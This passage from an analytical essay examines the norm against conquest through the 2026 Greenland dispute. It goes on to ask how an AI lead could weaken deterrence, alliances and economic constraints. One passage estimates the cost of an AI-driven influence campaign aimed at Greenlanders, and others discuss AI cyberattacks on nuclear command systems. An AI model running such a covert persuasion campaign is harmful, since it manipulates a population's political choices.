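The norm against conquest allows a purchase that the seller is free to refuse. In 1917 the United States bought what are now the US Virgin Islands from Denmark for $25 million. Secretary of State Robert Lansing had hinted that American troops might occupy the islands if Germany looked likely to get them, so Denmark was not entirely free to refuse. Today the UN Charter would forbid such a threat, and a treaty obtained by threatening force is void. A sale of Greenland would also need the consent of its people,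 whose right to self-determination Denmark recognises.

Free association would be lawful too. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau are independent states that receive American money and let the United States handle their defence. To make a similar arrangement, Greenland would first have to leave Denmark. Under a 2009 law, that requires a referendum in Greenland and the consent of the Danish parliament.

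Tariffs are harder to classify. Most governments do not regard economic pressure as "force" under the UN Charter. The Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 condemns economic coercion aimed at another state's sovereign rights, but treats it as interference rather than force. If Denmark had sold Greenland to escape a 25 percent tariff, the United States would have gained an enormous territory without attempting conquest.

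An invasion followed by annexation would have been plain conquest. A threat to invade unless Denmark signed Greenland over would also have broken the UN Charter, though lawyers could argue over whether refusing to rule out force counts as a threat.

### The American security case

Many of the shortest flight paths between Russia and the United States pass over the Arctic, and the radar at Pituffik Space Base in northwest Greenland gives early warning of missiles. Trump also wants to use the island for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. Melting sea ice is opening shipping routes nearby, and Russian submarines from northern bases have to pass near Greenland to reach the Atlantic.

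The administration argued that Denmark could not protect all this. Danish defences in Greenland had been thin, and Denmark partly admitted this by spending more. In January 2025 it agreed a 14.6 billion kroner (about $2 billion) package with Greenland and the Faroe Islands to improve "surveillance and assertion of sovereignty" (Government of Greenland, *First agreement on the Arctic and North Atlantic*, 2025). A year later Denmark had committed a total of 88 billion kroner to Arctic defence, nearly $250,000 for each inhabitant of Greenland, though a third of the money was for fighter jets it could also use elsewhere.

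The case for ownership was weaker than the case for better defences. American forces defend bases in Japan and Germany that the United States does not own, which undercuts Trump's claim in January 2026 that "You defend ownership, you don't defend leases." A better argument for ownership was that the government hosting a base can change. Britain had agreed in 2025 to hand the Chagos Islands, which include an important American base, to Mauritius, and Trump cited this as a reason to own Greenland. If Greenland became independent, it might ask American troops to leave.

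The agreement deals with that worry without transferring the land. It has no end date, bars non-NATO countries from keeping forces in Greenland and would still apply if Greenland became independent, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). It also lets the United States set up bases at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east.

It is hard to tell how much the United States gained from its threats. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026) reports that in January American negotiators wanted to remove every limit on their military presence. The final *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, provides for consultation and mutual agreement on further bases. If officials cannot agree within 90 days, ministers take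 over the talks. Greenland's leaders had offered closer defence ties before the crisis, so the United States might have got much of this by asking.

### What held Washington back

Trump dropped the threats of force and tariffs on the same day, when he was under several kinds of pressure, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which pressure mattered most. He may also never have meant to invade, and may only have wanted to frighten Denmark into selling. NBC News reported that he asked his most senior general what seizing Greenland would involve and then decided against it.

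The allied deployment made a bloodless seizure much harder. A few hundred European soldiers could not have defeated the United States, but they were a tripwire, and American troops might have had to kill some of them. Danish soldiers had standing orders to fight back without waiting for instructions. In March the Danish broadcaster DR reported that they had brought explosives to disable the runways at Nuuk and Kangerlussuaq, and blood to treat the wounded. The deployment did not calm the dispute at first, since Trump responded with tariffs.

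European governments also prepared to retaliate economically. On 21 January, the European Parliament suspended approval of a trade agreement with the United States, and the EU had tariffs ready on American goods worth €93 billion a year. France wanted to go further and use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an untested law that lets the EU restrict trade and investment when another country uses economic pressure against a member.

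Investors reacted before any European penalty took effect. On 20 January American share prices fell by about 2 percent, their worst day in three months, and the dollar and US government bonds fell too. The tariffs were one cause, and a sell-off in Japanese bonds was another. In Davos the next day, Trump blamed the fall in the stock market on "Iceland", apparently meaning Greenland.

Trump also had reason to expect opposition at home. Senators from both parties introduced bills to deny money for an attack on a NATO member. None had become law when he backed down, but Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, predicted that an invasion would lead to impeachment with Republican votes. A YouGov poll that month found that 8 percent of Americans favoured taking Greenland by force and 73 percent opposed it, while only 28 percent supported buying it.

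Greenlanders' opposition made a voluntary transfer unrealistic. In a January 2025 poll by the research firm Verian, 85 percent did not want to join the United States and 6 percent did. A year later, about 4,000 people protested in Nuuk, a city of roughly 20,000.

The United States also had little to gain from ownership, because it could already use the island. Under the 1951 defence agreement, updated in 2004, it could send more troops after informing the Danish and Greenlandic authorities (ARY News' *US, Denmark to renegotiate 1951 Greenland defence pact* (2026)). It once kept thousands of soldiers at 17 bases and installations there, and chose to shrink to about 200 at one base. An invasion would have put US bases all over Europe at risk to gain rights that Washington mostly had already.

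The market fall and the threat of retaliation best fit the timing of the retreat on tariffs. The existing treaty probably explains more about why force never became attractive. The treaty would have had the same effect even if conquest had been legal.

### Whether the norm needs its strongest supporter

The norm did not fail when the United States made its claim to Greenland, which suggests that it does not depend entirely on American enforcement. Governments far weaker than the United States refused to accept the claim and made it harder to pursue. In January, Denmark and seven other European countries issued a joint statement defending sovereignty and territorial integrity.

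However, they could make pursuing the claim more damaging to the United States by withholding things it still valued, including bases, trade and membership of a working alliance. Most of these ties came from the order that Washington built after 1945. These ties restrained the United States in 2026 even though its president had said he did not need international law. The case suggests that the norm can survive for a time without the strongest state's support, if that state still has something to lose.

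Self-interest also explains much of the European response. Denmark belongs to the EU and NATO, and its neighbours could expect to lose their own security if NATO collapsed. Trump also threatened Panama in early 2025, demanding control of its canal, but Panama had no such alliance behind it. In April 2025 it signed an agreement letting American troops train at bases it controlled. Panama kept the canal, but had much less outside help in facing the pressure.

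Allies can also depend too heavily on an enforcer to resist it fully. In July 2025, while Trump was still demanding Greenland, the *Agreement on defense cooperation* (2023, United Nations copy) took effect and gave American forces wide access to bases in Denmark itself. Denmark considered Russia a greater danger and needed American help against it.

### What threats do to a norm when no land changes hands

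The United States had recognised Danish sovereignty over Greenland several times. When it took over the island's defence in 1941, while Germany occupied Denmark, an official statement archived on ibiblio described American policy as "defending for Denmark her sovereignty over Greenland". The 2026 agreement reaffirms that sovereignty. The earlier promises did not prevent the threats, so Denmark has reason to doubt how long the new one will last.

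Scholars disagree about how much such threats harm the norm. Fazal was already calling it "crumbling" in spring 2025, after Trump's first demands that year. According to Goettlich, Hathaway sees Trump and his supporters as trying to bring back a world where states can use force without modern constraints. Goettlich, who also cites the threats against Greenland, Canada, Panama and Gaza, thinks governments are more likely to change how they apply the norm than to abandon it.

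Like the colonial-era restraint on conquest, a future rule might protect only some states, such as members of strong alliances, or it might exempt great powers in their own neighbourhoods. The Greenland case fits the second better. Denmark is rich, democratic and allied with the country that threatened it, so it should have been among the best-protected states under almost any version of the rule.

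Trump's arguments challenged the norm in two ways. He disputed Denmark's title to Greenland, much as Putin disputes Ukraine's, by writing that Denmark had no better claim than that "a boat landed there" centuries ago. He also rejected the authority of the rules by saying he did not need international law. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that this second kind of challenge does more damage to a norm.

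The most likely harm is weaker enforcement elsewhere. An American president who has demanded an ally's land is less convincing when asking others to punish a conqueror, and allies have more reason to doubt that Washington will join them. In its 2025 assessment, Denmark's military intelligence service named the United States as a potential threat for the first time. Russia's government newspaper praised Trump's campaign for Greenland and welcomed the strain it put on the alliance.

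Threats can also lead other governments to defend a rule more openly. O'Mahoney's theory of non-recognition implies that the European statement was useful in itself, because it showed each government that the others still accepted the norm. No new conquest attempt can clearly be traced to the Greenland crisis, but less than a year has passed, and a government that has become more willing to seize land may wait for a better opportunity.

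### How an AI lead would change the cost of losing legitimacy

The United States would have little need for AI to take Greenland. Under the US Army's rule of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, an occupation would take about 1,100 people, far fewer than the number of Americans stationed there during the Cold War. Cheaper fighting would therefore have made little difference. The loss of legitimacy mattered more, because it can deprive a government of help, trade and obedience. An AI lead could reduce several of these losses.

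A leading state might need fewer allies. American drones over the Middle East and Africa have relied on a relay station at Ramstein in Germany. Better satellites and autonomous drones could make such stations less important. Automated forces would also reduce the need for allied troops. An American government that expected to fight alone would then risk less by breaking up NATO.

The United States might also depend less on foreign customers. The EU bought about $370 billion of American goods in 2024, equal to about 1.3 percent of the US economy. If AI tripled the economy and these exports stayed the same, the share would fall to about 0.4 percent. But AI companies have very high fixed costs that foreign sales help to pay, so the United States could come to depend on foreign customers for AI instead. A much richer United States would also have less reason to care about Greenland's minerals,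 because it could more easily afford to buy them.

Machines could also weaken resistance inside the government. In April 2025 the Pentagon removed the American commander at Pituffik, Colonel Susannah Meyers, after she told staff that Vice President JD Vance's criticism of Denmark did not reflect the base. In January 2026 the Catholic archbishop for the US armed forces said soldiers could in good conscience disobey an order to attack Greenland. A president with robots would depend on fewer people who might refuse such an order, though designers could build the robots to reject it too.

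AI could most easily help a state avoid the norm altogether through persuasion. Danish intelligence monitored at least three Americans with ties to Trump whom it suspected of trying to turn Greenlanders against Denmark. AI could run a much larger campaign. If a conversation cost 10 cents, a year of daily conversations with each of Greenland's roughly 40,000 adults would cost about $1.5 million. If such a campaign helped win a referendum on independence, Greenland could then enter free association with the United States without any military seizure of territory.

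A covert AI influence campaign might also fail completely. Greenlanders knew what the United States wanted, and the pressure led their prime minister to say he would choose Denmark over the United States. If Greenlanders discovered the campaign, that reaction would probably grow stronger. Such a campaign could have a larger effect on Americans, since their opposition was one of the restraints on Trump and a government can easily reach its own citizens. But opponents would have AI too, unless the government controlled access to it.

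### What allies could still withhold

A country that leads in software still needs particular places and materials. An early-warning radar has to be where it can detect incoming missiles, however good the AI that reads its signals. Data centres need electricity and land, and American companies have planned very large ones in the Persian Gulf, where host governments can control both. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, drones and missiles. When it restricted exports in 2025, some carmakers had to stop production within weeks, and the United States made trade concessions to get supplies moving again.

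The clearest example of an ally's leverage is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Netherlands was one of the eight countries Trump threatened with tariffs. ASML sold 44 of the machines in 2024 for about €8.3 billion, or nearly €190 million each. The Dutch government can block their sale, as it has done with China since 2019 under American pressure.

Suppose chip factories in the United States had 100 of the machines and planned to add 25 a year. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries, after two years they would have 100 machines instead of 150. If it also stopped service and a tenth of the working machines broke down each year, only 81 would still work, a little over half the planned number. In a close AI race, an American government might hesitate to take that risk for Greenland, and investors who depend on new chips might object much sooner.

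The threat has serious weaknesses. A ban on sales to the United States would not affect the factories in Taiwan that supply most of American companies' AI chips. To stop that supply, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan, which had done nothing wrong. Washington could also retaliate. ASML makes its machines' light source in San Diego, so an American export ban could stop its production everywhere. The Dutch air force also depends on American F-35s.

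The Netherlands would be stronger if it acted with the rest of the EU. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU can restrict exports as well as imports if at least 15 of its 27 members, representing at least 65 percent of its population, agree. No single country has a veto. The procedure takes months, while American troops could occupy Nuuk in hours, so the EU would need to make the threat of restrictions believable before an invasion.

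The leverage would also disappear if the United States learned to make the machines itself. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers didn't start using the technology in large-scale production until about 2019. If AI shortened that work from 13 years to two or three, a government with enough chips in reserve could wait out the ban.

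## Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Denmark could not have beaten the United States in a war over Greenland, and the economic leverage of its allies may fade as AI improves. But a country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion without allies or exports, because it could destroy the invader's cities even after losing on the battlefield. If AI took that ability away, the strongest physical barrier to conquest would disappear.

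### How the threat of retaliation protects territory

Nuclear weapons let a country do great harm to an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which was usually necessary before. North Korea has about half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous even for the United States. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than an invader does about conquest.

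The same reasoning explains why nuclear weapons protect some places badly. Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982 although Britain was a nuclear power, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Neither attack threatened the survival of a nuclear state, so a nuclear response was not credible. Allies are an intermediate case. An American president would have to risk American cities to save Estonia, so the United States keeps troops in allied countries, partly as tripwires.

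Nuclear weapons also protect aggressors, as Russia's war against Ukraine has shown. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If a government could convincingly automate its nuclear response, its threats to defend newly seized land might be harder to dismiss than Russia's were in 2022.

Statistical studies find weaker effects than this theory suggests. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, 2015) re-examined earlier work which implied that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other. Using methods better suited to rare events, it found no significant difference. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict but not more wars. *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (Todd Sechser and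 Matthew Fuhrmann, 2017) found that nuclear states were no better than others at winning concessions through threats, including in territorial disputes.

These results do not show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent conquest. Few pairs of nuclear states exist, wars are rare, and no government has tried to conquer an entire nuclear-armed country. The studies are more informative about smaller conflicts. The idea that weapons which prevent large wars make small ones safer to start dates to the 1950s, according to *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*. Bell and Miller's results do not support this idea, although Altman's record of small seizures fits it.

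### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying the victim's weapons before they were launched. Those on submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

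Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* and later discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes, and by directing fleets of underwater drones. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a country with a large AI lead could afford to build a network of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines and drones to follow them.

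Physical limits make submarines difficult to find. Even on Pimpale's account, the satellites would detect them only intermittently, and the lasers would need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down. Most underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate covertly over long distances. A defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real submarines close to home, where its own forces can attack the drones. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

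Much faster research could make that forecast obsolete. A paper published by OpenAI considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of ordinary progress, but the United States would still rely on submarines designed decades earlier. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first submarine of the new Columbia class will take about 11 years to build. A navy therefore could not quickly replace submarines that had become detectable.

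A partial precedent is the US Navy's frequent success in tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, the United States could not count on destroying every submarine along with the Soviet missiles on land. Countries with small fleets are more vulnerable to such tracking. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and it normally keeps only one submarine on patrol.

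Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them, and an attacker that knows a truck's location more precisely needs fewer warheads to destroy it. Simple defences can help, including netting, dummy trucks and driving faster. If a truck doubles its speed, the area it could have reached since the last sighting becomes up to four times as large. A defender can also choose hiding places at random, which even a very intelligent machine could not predict. Continuous surveillance would defeat some of these tricks, but in a crisis the defender might shoot down the satellites.

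### Intercepting warheads

A missile defence has about 30 minutes to stop warheads that travel at roughly 20 times the speed of sound. It also has to tell them apart from decoys, which are much cheaper to build than interceptors. AI could help with prediction and with identifying decoys, but it would need good data on them, which rivals would try to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

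Pimpale expects AI to change the economics of missile defence by the mid-2030s. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than defending against them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, defence would be much cheaper than attack.

The example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile. Even that may be too optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and overheads are roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by about 70 to 80 percent. That could happen, since production includes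 a lot of engineering and office work, but factories and materials would still cost money. A country that was far richer than its rivals could also build the system without such large savings.

Better missile defence would give rivals a reason to deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon adds that a state could hide weapons near their targets in advance, so even perfect missile defence might not end the danger of nuclear attack.

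### Disrupting command systems

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars, bunkers and radio networks. Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt it, and AI models are already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale thinks the models are unlikely to take over a rival's warning system outright but could confuse it or make its operators doubt what they see. A short delay might be enough to stop the order if other weapons were already on their way.

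Governments can reduce this risk by keeping critical equipment off outside networks and using several independent systems. The attacker cannot test its software on the real target, because the victim might detect the test and mistake it for the start of a war. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

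Such arrangements make retaliation more certain, but they can make an accidental war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that governments will be more tempted to automate such decisions if they doubt that their weapons would survive an attack. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that governments have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means in practice.

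### Why a 99 percent success rate is not enough

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, whether on the ground or in flight. On average, two still arrive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none arrives is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify a first strike. If π is the chance of complete success, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the strike itself, the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The last column of the table applies this formula to the 200 warheads, leaving out I.

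| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives | Smallest prize worth the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Below one in a billion | Over a billion times D |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 6.5 times D |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.22 times D |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% | 0.02 times D |

In the last column, the damage is the same however many warheads arrive. This is too simple, since two would do much less harm than 20. But losing even two large cities would probably outweigh the gain from taking any province.

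An attacker could reach these percentages by combining several imperfect systems. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of the warheads and missile defences stopped 80 percent of the rest, 1 percent of the original warheads would get through. If those rates rose to 99 and 95 percent, the chance that none of the 200 arrived would be about 90 percent.

Small arsenals are much more vulnerable than large ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads and China about 600. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would have a 61 percent chance of stopping all of North Korea's but only a 0.2 percent chance of stopping all of China's. AI could therefore weaken the smaller nuclear powers' deterrents long before it threatened those of Russia, China or the United States.

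In reality, the warheads' fates would be linked. An attacker that missed one submarine would miss every warhead on board, and one software fault could disable a whole missile defence. Fearon's strongest argument is that nobody could test such an operation realistically beforehand. An AI system might report a 99.9 percent chance of success, but a president would have no record of similar attacks to check that number against.

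A less ambitious aim is to limit the damage from retaliation. Many academics think this makes little difference, because even a few surviving warheads would be catastrophic. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If American leaders thought AI could reduce the damage that much, they might take greater risks in a crisis, even if they didn't expect to prevent all retaliation.

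### The dispute over a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that a lead of a few months in AI could be enough for one country to dominate the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In his account, AI would first automate AI research, and the resulting systems would then do decades of military research in a few years.

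In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals with, for example, cyberweapons or drones while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove those deterrents, leaving every rival at the state's mercy. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could lead to either, but they name possible weapons without showing that any would work.

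Others think the conditions for a decisive strategic advantage are very hard to meet. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) report that a forthcoming paper by Coates finds such an advantage unlikely for technical reasons. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list decisive "wonder weapons" among five security problems that advanced AI might create. Fearon accepts that such weapons are worth considering but does not think them likely enough to justify an all-out arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

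Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that people can know in advance whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. They suggest that humans wondering about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to be humble about any list of countermeasures. But as Fearon points out, if we assume AI could have any ability consistent with physics, no policy offers protection. For example, an AI that could control the minds of a country's generals would be a danger with or without nuclear weapons.

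Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI would improve. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive gradual progress, because rivals would have time to build decoys and change their procedures. They are much less sure it would survive if AI went from human level to far beyond it within months. Rivals would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean, but they might not notice a dangerous improvement in the software that analyses data the attacker already has. The attacker would still need to build enough weapons and train its forces. AI could speed up both, but trusting the software would remain a huge gamble.

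The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949 and did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy takes this as evidence that political and moral limits can matter even when one side has a large technological lead. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. A state that could disarm its rival at little risk to itself would be more tempted than the United States was.

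### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will try to stop a rival before it gets that far. Under their idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect others to sabotage its project. Those states might begin by spying, then secretly damage the training of a new model. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or power stations with cyberweapons, then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

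Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. They want governments to make the situation safer by agreeing on what each kind of attack means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. If this worked, no state would get the chance to conquer the others, and competing projects might agree to limits instead of racing.

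Deciding when to act would be hard. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that AI has no single threshold at which one country suddenly becomes supreme. The gap between countries is what matters, so a government would have to judge how far ahead its rival was and would soon be. If it attacked too early, it might start a war over an ordinary commercial project. If it waited too long, the rival would already have copies of the finished model. Pimpale also thinks sabotage can work only early on.

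In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the sabotage could itself lead to nuclear war. Orders might not reach everyone involved, and one unauthorised or misunderstood attack could set off retaliation. They acknowledge that an unrestrained AI race would also raise this risk, so their objection does not show that MAIM would be more dangerous than such a race. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Lonergan treats the whole scenario as an example of hype about military AI.

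Another weakness of the analogy with nuclear deterrence is that a state relying on sabotage may have to attack repeatedly to keep a rival from pulling ahead, whereas a nuclear power can deter an invasion for decades without firing a missile. Each attack also gives the rival a chance to improve its defences. Missile strikes on data centres would violate another state's sovereignty, though they would not normally be conquest.

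### How fear could cause a preventive war

Karl Mueller stresses, in the same RAND collection as Fearon, that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government might attack because it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if the rival could never have done so. The commitment problem makes such fears hard to calm.

Suppose a government rates the harm of being dominated by a rival at 100, thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's project, and expects the resulting war to do 20 units of harm. Attacking makes sense only if the government sees more than a 40 percent chance that waiting will lead to domination. If the expected harm from war is 40, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and if it is more than 50, attacking never makes sense. The government therefore has to be fairly sure of the threat and of its own ability to stop it, and has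 to expect a tolerable war. The last condition is especially hard to meet when both sides are nuclear powers.

This helps explain why, in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Zachary Burdette and colleagues doubt that such a war will happen. Patell and Guest place the article at the sceptical extreme of the debate and Hendrycks and colleagues at the other. Rendall and colleagues, citing a RAND working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, say it is hard to imagine a great power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously until very late, and they cannot be confident of destroying a programme whose researchers and software can move elsewhere.

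History mostly supports the sceptics. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did, although China had no bomb until 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An AI project in a non-nuclear country may therefore be in more danger than one in China or the United States.

Rendall and colleagues still worry that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Waiting is also less reassuring in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff, because a country that stops developing AI may let its rival win, whereas two nuclear powers can both survive by doing nothing. Public talk of winning, such as Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, makes this fear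 worse.

Researchers disagree about whether slower development would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so fast and open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks a race would make companies and governments careless. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a government would probably give up first if it thought a decisive weapon was close. The leading country could also try to reassure its rivals through restraint.

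### What each outcome would mean for borders

If nuclear retaliation remains reliable, no AI lead will make it safe to conquer Russia, China or the United States. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and about 150 have neither nuclear weapons nor a formal alliance with a country that might use them on their behalf. A nuclear power with much better AI could defeat many of these 150 countries easily, and its nuclear weapons would discourage others from sending troops to help. The countries without this protection would depend more than they do now on sanctions and the other penalties that enforce the norm. Fearon guesses that AI will usually help defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground, but that would help little if the defender cannot get similar technology.

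A partial loss of deterrence could make some borders safer and others less safe. If the United States could greatly limit the damage from a Russian nuclear strike, its promise to defend Estonia would be more believable. But the United States could also take another country's territory with less fear of Russia. Rivals would probably build more weapons and put them on higher alert, which would raise the risk of an accidental war even if nobody tried to seize land.

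If one state could disarm all the others, it could break the norm against conquest and no outside power could safely stop it. The norm would then depend on whether that state wanted more territory and whether its own citizens, soldiers and officials objected.

Long before that point, countries without nuclear protection may try to build their own weapons. Fearon thinks AI could make this easier, even for states with few experts. But a new arsenal would be small at first, and small arsenals are the easiest for a country with advanced AI to destroy. A government that started to build one could provoke the attack it was trying to deter.

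## One country outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also come to dominate the others without disarming them first. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that the leader in AI might eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He describes the argument as speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

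### Why a lead in output could widen

The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. If both grow at the same steady rate, it will still be about eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this pattern to end once AI and robots can do nearly all human work. Today a country that builds more factories also has to find people to work in them. If machines could do that work, the country could spend part of its output on more machines, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

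The simplest version of the model is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Davidson gives an example of two countries on the same growth path, one with 50 percent more output than the other. At 3 percent growth, the smaller country needs about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. It stays 14 years behind as growth speeds up, but the gap in output widens. If output doubles every seven years, the leader is two doublings ahead and four times as large. If it doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and 128 times as large.

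A lead can also widen without any acceleration, as long as one country keeps growing faster than the rest. Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output, roughly the American share, grows 30 percent a year while everyone else grows 3 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at one third and rises about 26 percent a year. The country passes half of world output in about five years and 90 percent in about fourteen. By then the other countries produce 50 percent more than they did at the start, but their share of world output has fallen from 75 percent to about 10 percent.

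The result depends heavily on how fast the others grow. The table keeps the leader at 30 percent a year.

| Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader has half of world output | Years until it has 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 10% | 7 | 20 |
| 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 25% | 28 | 84 |

No large economy is growing at anything like 30 percent a year. The illustration also assumes that the leader can keep its technology to itself and get everything it needs to keep growing.

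### Trade and raw materials

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as one economy. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and stopped trading with other countries, the countries producing the other 75 percent could still trade among themselves, and in Davidson's model this larger bloc would grow faster. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

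One country might reach half of world output by itself if it repeated Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in that period. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 percent of the total. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two-thirds. The eightfold figure is probably too high, however. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share only tripled between 1700 and 1870, from about 3 to 9 percent. A threefold rise would bring the United States to exactly half and China to about 43 percent.

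No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips are the clearest example. Davidson imagines that a country with more than half of world output suddenly stops trading and that output falls by two-thirds everywhere. The country would still have more than half, and it could recover in about four years at 30 percent annual growth, or 19 months if output doubled every year. But the losses might be unequal. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost only a third of theirs, its share would fall to 43 percent. Davidson thinks it more plausible that the leader would separate gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to get a better deal.

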